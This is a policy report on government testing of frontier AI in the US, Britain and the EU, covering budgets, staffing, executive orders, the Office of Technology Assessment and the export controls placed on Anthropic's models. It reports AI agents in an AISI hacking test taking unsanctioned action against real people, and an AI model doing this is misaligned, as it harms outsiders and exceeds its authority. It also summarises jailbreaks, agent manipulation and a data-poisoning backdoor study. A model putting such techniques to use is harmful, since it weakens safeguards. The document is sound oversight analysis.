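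Re-analysing the raw data would carry over only partly to AI. A drug trial produces a fairly standard set of records, and doctors mostly agree on what counts as a heart attack. Evaluators with the full records of an AI test could find scoring mistakes and failed runs that the developer had left out. But as with a vendor's test, re-analysis would not show whether the developer had asked the right questions.

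Delegation to company employees transfers least well to AI. An authorised Boeing engineer decides whether evidence meets a written rule, and aviation has thousands of such rules. Some of the rules behind MCAS were already out of date, and the assumption that pilots react within three seconds dates from the 1960s. AI has no agreed rule on how much help with hacking is too much, so a company employee acting for the government would be setting the standard as well as judging whether the company had met it. Private auditors paid by developers, as the White House accord envisages, would have much the same problem.

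Governments could still use what developers' employees know by giving them a direct line to the evaluators and legal protection for using it. Governments could also require developers to report any significant change after a test. MCAS became dangerous partly because Boeing made it much more powerful while some safety documents still described the earlier version. AI developers also often change a model's tools and safeguards after testing it.

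Fees could pay for AI evaluators too, and Carpenter's results suggest that the number of reviewers the money pays for matters most. But the FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, while only a handful build frontier models. If one refused to pay or moved its work abroad, the evaluators could lose a large part of their budget, so Congress would probably need to guarantee a minimum budget from taxes.

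A ten-month review deadline like the FDA's would be too slow for products that developers replace every few months. A permanent team that follows each developer from one model to the next, as the FAA's office follows Boeing, would work better if it had far more staff relative to its workload than that office has.

Both agencies also learn from their mistakes in ways AI evaluators may not. Investigators traced the Lion Air crash to MCAS quickly because airliners carry flight recorders, and doctors report side effects to the FDA long after it approves a drug. A utility that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one, so evaluators might not find out that they had cleared a dangerous system.

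## Who tests advanced AI for governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The United States and Britain each have a small institute of specialists that tests frontier AI models with the developers' permission. Neither government can withhold approval from a model, as the FAA can from an aircraft and the FDA from a drug. The European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents and access from developers since August 2026, but it has less testing experience and contracts out some of the work.

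### The American centre and its three names

In November 2023 Joe Biden's administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST, which develops measurement methods and does little regulation. Companies were used to working with NIST, but it had no enforcement powers the institute could use, so the institute relied on agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to their main new models before and after release. Around the end of that year NIST announced that the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model before its release.

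In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". According to NIST (2025), the center would stay at NIST and become industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It was given its third name after Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the new vocabulary.

According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.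 That task is closer to trade negotiation than to testing, and it gives the centre a reason to play down findings that a foreign regulator could quote.

The US government publishes no regular count of CAISI's staff. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The British institute said it had over 100 technical staff in 2025, so CAISI may have had around 30 people who could test a model, if both figures count the same kinds of job. CAISI's best-known technical staff, such as Paul Christiano, came from outside government. Most newer recruits are hired for fixed terms of up to four years.

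The centre can also use people it does not employ. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, specialists from other agencies may join its evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the centre convenes. They stay on their own agencies' payrolls, like the Justice Department's lawyers who deal with the Super Intelligence Force. A weapons chemist at an Energy Department laboratory can therefore help with a single test without being detailed to the centre, as long as the home agency is willing to spare the chemist's time.

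By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first having to get around its refusals. The centre has averaged about two evaluations a month since the first agreements. That is fast for a team of around 30, which suggests that many of the evaluations used existing tests.

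### The halt to published reports

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that in early June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had already told the centre to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Testing inside the government continued.

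Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. Others were annoyed with him because they thought the executive order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. OpenAI spoke up for the centre in talks with the administration. David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by anyone would slow the release of new models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that outside researchers can build on published findings and that American businesses can learn from them which Chinese models have security holes. The White House could warn businesses about Chinese models without publishing anything about an American company.

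The centre's later reports follow that pattern. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. That month it also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which reports a joint British and American test of a model by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The centre has also issued guidance under its new name, including a document, listed in NIST's news, on how to prepare for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The halt seems to have continued for American models, although the government has not announced that it treats them differently.

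For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the centre finished a 21-page assessment 22 days later. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

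The comparison chart uses a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. The scale lets the centre compare models that took somewhat different tests, and the report gives a margin of error for each score. GLM-5.2 would help users develop working cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Its safeguards matter less than those of a model available only through its developer, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get round them.

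The government gives customers of American developers nothing like this. Even before June, the centre's best-known assessments from 2025 and 2026 covered Chinese models, including two by DeepSeek. It had published only a few reports from more than 40 evaluations. The halt therefore removed less information than the dispute suggests, though it also removed the chance that the centre would publish more as its agreements with American companies grew.

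The official reason for the pause was to allow time to carry out the executive order, whose main deadline for agencies passed at the start of August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November they were still waiting for assessments of American models, judging by the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

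### Who the centre answers to

Formally, CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. Arvind Raman currently holds both the CAISI and NIST jobs. CAISI also has an informal line to the White House.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating AI model safety as a national security issue, which justifies secrecy and leaves less attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain such major decisions in public.

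The defenders' hope that closeness to the White House will bring the centre more influence is plausible, because the centre had little say in the decision on Anthropic's models. But so far the critics have more evidence. White House officials stopped the centre's reports and removed its announcement, and there is no public sign that the closer relationship has brought it any money. Still, an informal reporting line does not prove that officials interfered with the centre's findings, and nobody has described a case in which an official changed one. A formal arrangement might protect the staff better, because it would leave a record of who asked for what.

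Cairncross, one of the two people the arrangement was reportedly built around, left in November 2026. Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Kirsten Davies, chosen to succeed him, is the Pentagon's chief information officer and was a senior cybersecurity executive at Unilever. She would understand a technical report much better than Cairncross, who had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee. Jay Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is running the cyber office until the Senate confirms her. If CAISSI's officials still report to that office, he is one of their informal supervisors.

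### Money and the bills in Congress

The centre gets $10 million a year from Congress. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving agencies' computer systems. The loan brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million, according to Transformer. A loan is a poor way to pay permanent staff, since it runs out and agencies are normally expected to repay at least part of it.

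The main bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write the centre into law, so that a later administration could not simply abolish it, and provide $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within Commerce. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department instead. They worry that Commerce's role of promoting business can conflict with finding fault with a company's product.

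Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Two people told Transformer he withdrew it because House rules stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets, and the ceiling was $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the larger sum.

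The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, and by late July it was waiting for a vote in the full House. It will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control. Members of both parties support the centre, so a new version would have a good chance, but it would take several more months. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and a separate spending law would have to provide it.

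The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, take the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit developers. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Most Democrats opposed a part of the draft that would override state AI laws, so its sponsors have tried to pass other parts separately. The centre would need more staff than it has now to decide which auditors are competent and catch those that are not.

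### Executive Order 14409

The executive order behind the publishing halt, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second testing system. It covers what the order calls advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, describes how it works:

1. A developer volunteers a model for evaluation.
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, develop the benchmark and set the threshold together.
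3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If so, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The designation does not let anyone block a release, and the order states that it creates no licence or permit for developing or publishing a model. But a company that declines to take part may worry about how the government will treat it later. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which showed that the government had other ways to stop a release.

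Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access instead of 30. Thirty days is probably enough to run an established benchmark, since the centre took 22 days to test GLM-5.2. But it leaves no time to build a new replica of a utility's control system, so testers can use only the ones they already have. It may also be enough time to notice an unexpected new ability in a model, but not to measure it well.

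The public does not know who does the testing. The NSA is an obvious candidate because it breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, so it employs many people who know how real attacks work. But it also uses software flaws itself, which gives it an interest in what a model finds and is a reason for caution. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the centre reportedly has a role in the new system. But its official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, and the order only requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. According to the Journal, a national security memo from the same period left the centre out of its section on AI threats.

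The order also directed OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, though few of its recruits are likely to design classified hacking tests.

The White House reportedly finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. It did not publish the contents or the date companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for an unclassified account of how it decides to limit access to models. They argued that an unpredictable process could push customers towards Chinese models.

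*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes the main case against the order. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Developers' staff without security clearances may not learn the threshold for their own models, and neither may the people who defend power companies and banks. By contrast, drug approvals and car safety rules rest on published criteria that a court or a journalist can examine later.

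Hickok accepts that secrecy has a purpose, because a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. It would also let developers train their models on the questions. These are good reasons to classify the questions, but weaker reasons to hide how many models the NSA has tested, how many crossed the threshold, or who checks the benchmark. Publishing that information would not help an attacker much. Senator Budd preferred that the NSA and the testing centre work together, with the centre publishing what it could.

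### The White House Accord and its auditors

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. It leaves most of the checking to the companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

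The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a company monitors for attempts to design a pathogen, and the monitoring works exactly as intended. An auditor could truthfully approve it even if the model could also help someone disable a water plant, a risk nobody had thought to monitor. To notice the gap, an auditor needs people who know the technology and the freedom to look beyond the risks the company has listed.

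Auditors also lack an agreed method for testing AI agents. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods would only check the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester has to read every step, because the agent might have made a serious mistake on the way to the right result.

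The companies choose and pay their auditors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluators, but the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance with the accord. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring expects to raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow down AI development.

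The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its promises into law. Some states have acted sooner. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, so a state may decide who is qualified to audit AI before the federal government does. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require some of the same things as the accord, including outside evaluation.

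Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testers are for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that they could check the auditors by repeating a few of an auditor's tests each year and comparing the results. This would take far fewer people than testing every model. CAISSI would be the natural body to do this, but according to Crowell & Moring, the accord does not assign it that role.

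### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain started earlier and with more money. In April 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the government's Bletchley Park summit, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had a budget of £66 million for 2025–26.

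Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ mostly because they use different figures for the centre's funding. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, or 5.9 times the centre's $15 million including the loan. Eight times the $10 million from Congress would be $80 million, slightly less than $88 million. Both ratios therefore fit a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

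The gap in resources is large, though the ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference in testing. The British total also covers outside research, including a £15 million programme on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The American figure leaves out the specialists whom other agencies lend for particular tests. The budget figures also leave out the British institute's priority use of government supercomputers, which adds to its advantage.

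Pay does not explain the gap in staff. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $86,000 to $193,000. A vacancy at the American centre in February 2026 had a much higher minimum salary and a slightly higher maximum. Britain adds a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil service pay, and for the most senior jobs the allowance is larger than the basic salary. This lets the institute pay specialists more without changing pay for the rest of the department. Even so, a researcher could earn several times as much at Google DeepMind, which is also in London.

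AISI also recruits people who have worked at AI developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also serves as the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director, as Transformer first reported. Many of the technical staff are civil servants on contracts of about two years, and others come on loan from departments or on secondment from universities. Britain therefore shares the US problem of short stays, although a team of more than 100 can lose several people a month and still have someone who knows how a test works.

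British conflict-of-interest rules rely more on the employer and less on criminal law than section 208 does. Civil servants must declare shareholdings and outside interests that their work could affect, and their department decides whether they should sell the holdings or stay away from a task. Ian Hogarth, the investor who has chaired the institute since it was a taskforce, agreed in 2023 to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that AISI tests. Departing staff need their department's permission to take some jobs, for up to two years for senior officials. The department rarely explains how it treats individual testers, so outsiders can't tell how often former DeepMind employees stay out of tests of Google models.

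AISI publishes far more than CAISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described how its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, but also gave evidence that safeguards were improving. Testers needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting dangerous biological answers from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This result is useful to officials because it measures the effort an attacker needs, whereas a pass-or-fail test would have given both models the same result.

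The institute says that in 2025 it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses. It and Anthropic also ran the largest study so far of data poisoning, in which an attacker hides harmful examples in a model's training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size tested. But the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

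In a third study, with the security company Gray Swan, AISI reports that it identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. These were the successful attempts in a public competition where people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, a success rate of roughly 3.4 per cent. The result shows that determined people can manipulate these agents, but many of the successes probably used the same few weaknesses, so the number of separate flaws must be much smaller than 62,000.

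Developers' own documents support the view that AISI's work is useful. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. However, the companies decide what goes into those reports, and by then the White House had told the centre to keep its assessments private. Anthropic has said separately that the centre's researchers tested its safeguards. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which institute is more visible than of which has better testers.

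Testing carries its own risks. AISI itself disclosed that in 2026 AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Evaluators therefore need staff who can contain a model and notice quickly when it gets out, as well as staff who can design a good test. Governments that hire only for test design may endanger the public.

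The institute shares many of its methods with other governments. Its free testing software, Inspect, has users in governments, companies and universities. In 2026 it released a tool that saves computing time by repeating a test only until the estimate is precise enough. In October it also published guidance on gaps that appear in testing while companies train and evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

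AISI has no legal power over developers and works through voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes its findings could refuse to hand over its next model. Its influence comes from its close ties to the rest of government, especially the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on protecting networks.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office within its digital department in 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI products, but the Commission alone supervises the general-purpose models behind many of them. Among these models, those with "systemic risk" face the strictest duties, and the law presumes that any model trained using more than 10^25 calculations is in this group.

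The Office is the only one of the three bodies with legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also evaluate a model, through an interface or its source code, if the documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

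In 2025 the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, most of them lawyers, policy officials and people who promote the use of AI. A smaller unit works on model safety. The Office fills technical jobs mostly with contract and temporary staff, who can usually stay for up to six years. In 2024 it recruited its first technology specialists on contracts with a basic salary of very roughly €4,000 to €5,600 a month, depending on experience. Foreign residents get an extra allowance, and staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax. Their pay is still far below AISI's senior salaries, and developers pay much more than either body.

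Contract staff at the EU AI Office must normally also be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most of the Americans and Britons who have worked at frontier developers. Few of these companies are based in the EU, and the best known is Mistral, in France. The Office therefore has to attract Europeans back from London or California, or train people who have never worked on a frontier model.

Governments in the EU can also lend staff to the Office. A seconded national expert resembles an American detailee in that the home employer keeps paying the salary, while the Commission adds a daily allowance. Secondments initially last six months to two years, and normally no more than four years in total. This is a good way to bring in a specialist from a national cybersecurity agency. However, the expert returns to the government that sent them, and that government may have views on how strictly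 Brussels should treat a company from its own country.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and can be reappointed. They advise the Office and can formally alert it if they think a model poses a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can appoint panel members to conduct evaluations on its behalf. Members must be independent of any AI developer, whereas Trump's science council includes the head of one. The EU's experts are therefore less likely to favour a company, but the rule excludes most of the people who know the most about unreleased models.

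The Office buys evaluations to fill the remaining gap. In 2025 it announced a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, covering subjects such as chemical and biological risks, hacking, loss of control over AI, and manipulation of people. The Office still needs its own specialists to judge what it buys, and conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when only a few firms can do such tests.

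Most large developers have also signed a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. It commits them to report on the safety of their most capable models and, in many cases, to use independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, like the White House accord, but companies that do not follow it must still show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can punish violations of the Act.

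The AI Office has little public record as a tester. In 2025 the European Commission joined Britain, Japan, Singapore and others in an exercise on testing AI agents, the third run by the international network of AI institutes, according to AISI. The Office can learn methods there without producing a result about a particular company. No assessment of an individual model under its new powers appears to be public yet, but those powers took effect only four months ago. The first time a developer resists will show more about the Office's technical staff than the current figures do, because the company's engineers will look for every mistake in the test.

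### The three bodies side by side

The table gives the latest figures for each body. The American staff number is an estimate from a press ratio.

| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million from Congress (fiscal 2026), plus about $5 million from a loan (2026) | £66 million, about $88 million (2025–26) | No separate total for testing; a tender of about €9 million for outside work (2025) |
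| Staff | Perhaps 30 technical staff (estimate, July 2026), plus specialists from other agencies | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 125 in all, with a minority on the safety of models (2025) |
| Main routes of entry | Hires for up to four years (February 2026 vacancy); other agencies' experts for particular tests (May 2026) | Contracts of about two years, loans and secondments (2025) | Contract and temporary staff, usually for up to six years; national experts for up to four; a panel of up to 60; paid suppliers (rules as of 2025) |
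| Legal powers over developers | None; voluntary agreements (2026). The NSA director can designate a model but not block it (since June 2026) | None; voluntary agreements (2026) | Demand documents and access, restrict or withdraw a model, fine up to 3 per cent of turnover (since 2 August 2026) |
| Published tests | Two reports on Chinese models after the halt (July 2026), out of more than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 and others since | A report on trends across models (December 2025), studies with developers (2025), a joint test of Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Joint exercises with other governments (third one in 2025); no public assessment of a single model found (December 2026) |

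## How much expertise a mix supplies, and whether it reaches the decision

Not all of CAISSI's 30 or so technical staff and the British institute's 100 are testing models at full capacity on any given day, because newcomers spend months learning the job and some people work only part of the week. At a coordination body, most of the staff can't test models. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much technical work a staff can do, given these limits.

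### What one posting yields

One posting yields

w × (T − r) / T

full-time specialists, where T is the number of months the person stays, r is the number of months they need to learn the job, and w is the share of full-time hours they work. An engineer on loan for twelve months who needs three of them to learn the job yields 9/12, or 0.75. If the engineer worked half the week, the posting would yield 0.375. Someone without technical depth counts as zero, however good they are at everything else.

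Suppose a coordination body has a team of twelve, made up of the kinds of people who work for real bodies. Six are detailees, one of whom has tested the kind of system under review. Three are political appointees and one is a former official, and none of these four has technical depth. The last two are an outside expert who works half-time, which is about what the 130-day limit allows, and a specialist on a two-year term.

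| Who | w | T (months) | r (months) | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailee who has tested such systems | 1 | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| One half-time expert | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 0.42 |
| One fixed-term specialist | 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Five other detailees, three appointees, one former official | – | – | – | 0 |
| All twelve | | | | 2.00 |

The team of twelve supplies two full-time specialists. The learning times are guesses because agencies rarely record when a newcomer becomes useful, so it makes sense to vary them along with everything else.

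| Change to the team | Full-time specialists |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Everyone stays twice as long, or learns the job in half the time | 2.25 |
| Nobody ever leaves | 2.5 |
| A second detailee has tested such systems | 2.75 |
| The expert works one day a week | 1.75 |
| Each technical post stands empty for two months before a successor arrives | 1.8 |
| The specialist waits six months for a security clearance before learning the job | 1.75 |
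| The whole team disbands after four months | 0.5 |

Doubling everyone's stay adds only a quarter of a specialist, while replacing one generalist detailee with one who has run tests adds three-quarters. With only three technical people, one of them half-time, the team cannot exceed 2.5 specialists. The leader of a team like this can help most by asking for the right people by name.

The four-month case matters because the Super Intelligence Force has a 120-day charter. The fixed-term specialist would leave just as they finished learning the job, and the detailee would have one productive month. But the result depends heavily on how long people take to learn the job. If all three technical people needed only one month, because they had done similar work in government before, the team would supply 1.9 specialists, almost as much as the year-long team. A short-lived task force should therefore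 prefer people who already know the work to more brilliant people who don't.

The measure leaves out several things, some of them more important than what it counts:

- **Quality.** An engineer who has spent years building simulated networks for hacking tests may be worth several who have run other people's tests.
- **Field.** A hacking specialist can't stand in for a chemist, so a total of 2.0 may mean that the team covers two subjects and has nobody for a third.
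- **Access.** Someone who cannot get at the developer's model, or the raw records of its tests, can only read what the developer chooses to write. No number of specialists makes up for that.
- **Other skills.** The nine people who count as zero may do most of the work of framing the question and turning the result into advice.

Two full-time specialists could read a developer's safety report critically, write the requirements for a contractor's test and rescore a sample of the answers. They could not build a replica of a power company's control system quickly enough to be useful. If CAISSI's 30 technical staff each stay for four years and take four months to learn the job, they supply the equivalent of 27.5 trained specialists, about fourteen times as many as the two-person team. A coordination body is therefore better off using the centre's testers than trying to match them.

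### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once built a more substantial mix for itself, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in October 1972 to give itself its own advisers. In the 1960s it had roughly the same problem with executive agencies that governments now have with AI developers, because the people who understood a programme were the people who wanted it approved. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

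A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Its chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and decided which studies went ahead. Committee chairs made most of the requests for studies, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.

OTA's budget rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. The 1995 budget equals $33.4 million in 2019 dollars, more than three times what Congress gives CAISSI. Congress capped the office at 143 employees from 1985, but budget documents show as many as 210 in fiscal 1993. The Congressional Research Service thinks the higher figures may include contractors.

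The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported in *The Assessment Process* that it had about 200 staff. Two-thirds were researchers, and 58 per cent of those had doctorates. About 40 per cent of the researchers were temporary, recruited for a particular study. OTA therefore also relied on temporary expertise, with roughly 50 such researchers, but it had a large core of about 80 regular researchers to organise the work.

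A study usually took one to two years and went through these steps:

1. Staff checked that the office had the people and money for the request and that both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board.
2. The office set up an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, which met two or three times. It deliberately chose people who disagreed and did not ask them to reach a consensus.
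3. Staff gathered data, visited sites and held workshops. Contractors did case studies or analysed data where the staff lacked the skill.
4. Staff wrote the report, and outside experts reviewed the draft.
5. The board authorised its release. The committee that had asked for the study received it first, and then the public.

Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in OTA's panels and workshops. OTA remained responsible for every conclusion, so a panel member from an interested company could argue with a draft but not rewrite it. The reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

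The 1972 law barred the office from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it never ran tests itself. Its researchers could find fault with a test and explain it to a committee, two of the three abilities that depend on technical depth, but they had to get the raw results from others. That mattered little for most of its subjects, because universities and federal laboratories had published plenty. Frontier AI would be much harder for such an office to evaluate, because the developers hold most of the evidence.

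OTA was productive for its size. In fiscal 1994 it delivered 51 publications, including 22 full assessments, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1995). Another 44 studies were under way, about one for every three researchers.

Supporters and critics both complained that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. The office tried to make up for this by giving briefings and testimony while studies were still in progress, but it is hard to tell how well that worked.

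The accusation of bias did more damage. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, that cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the missile shield programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review it, who praised it and told him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence and accused part of OTA of wanting to discredit the programme. In the same paper, Heritage found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, later said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

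Both sides may have been sincere. Once a president has committed himself to a technology, a finding that it will not work looks political no matter who writes it. OTA's permanent staff and bipartisan board did not protect it from that suspicion. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, which made it easy for Republicans to see the office as working for the Democrats.

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink government, beginning with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, praised the professionals at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but argued that the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving most of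 its analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million. His amendment failed in the end, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*.

Later events mostly count against the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Congress at first asked the National Academies, a private body of eminent scientists, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO began assessing technologies only in 2002, with a pilot study of biometrics at the border. It would not have needed a pilot if other agencies had already been doing the same work. Between then and April 2020 it published 16 assessments, fewer than OTA had delivered in 1994 alone. GAO set up a larger science team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

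Congress never repealed the 1972 law, which still provides for the office, its board, its director's six-year term and its power to request information from agencies. But the office has had no money since early 1996. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final spending act left the money out. The bill to write CAISSI into law would not guarantee the centre any money either, so it too could exist in law without funding.

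### The Mythos and Fable decisions

The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models is the best recent test of whether expertise inside the American government affects its decisions. The question is how much anyone used the testing centre's specialists.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend software. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The ban also covered citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic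 to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable to get round its safeguards. The government was concerned that this gave users of the public model the abilities of Mythos, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

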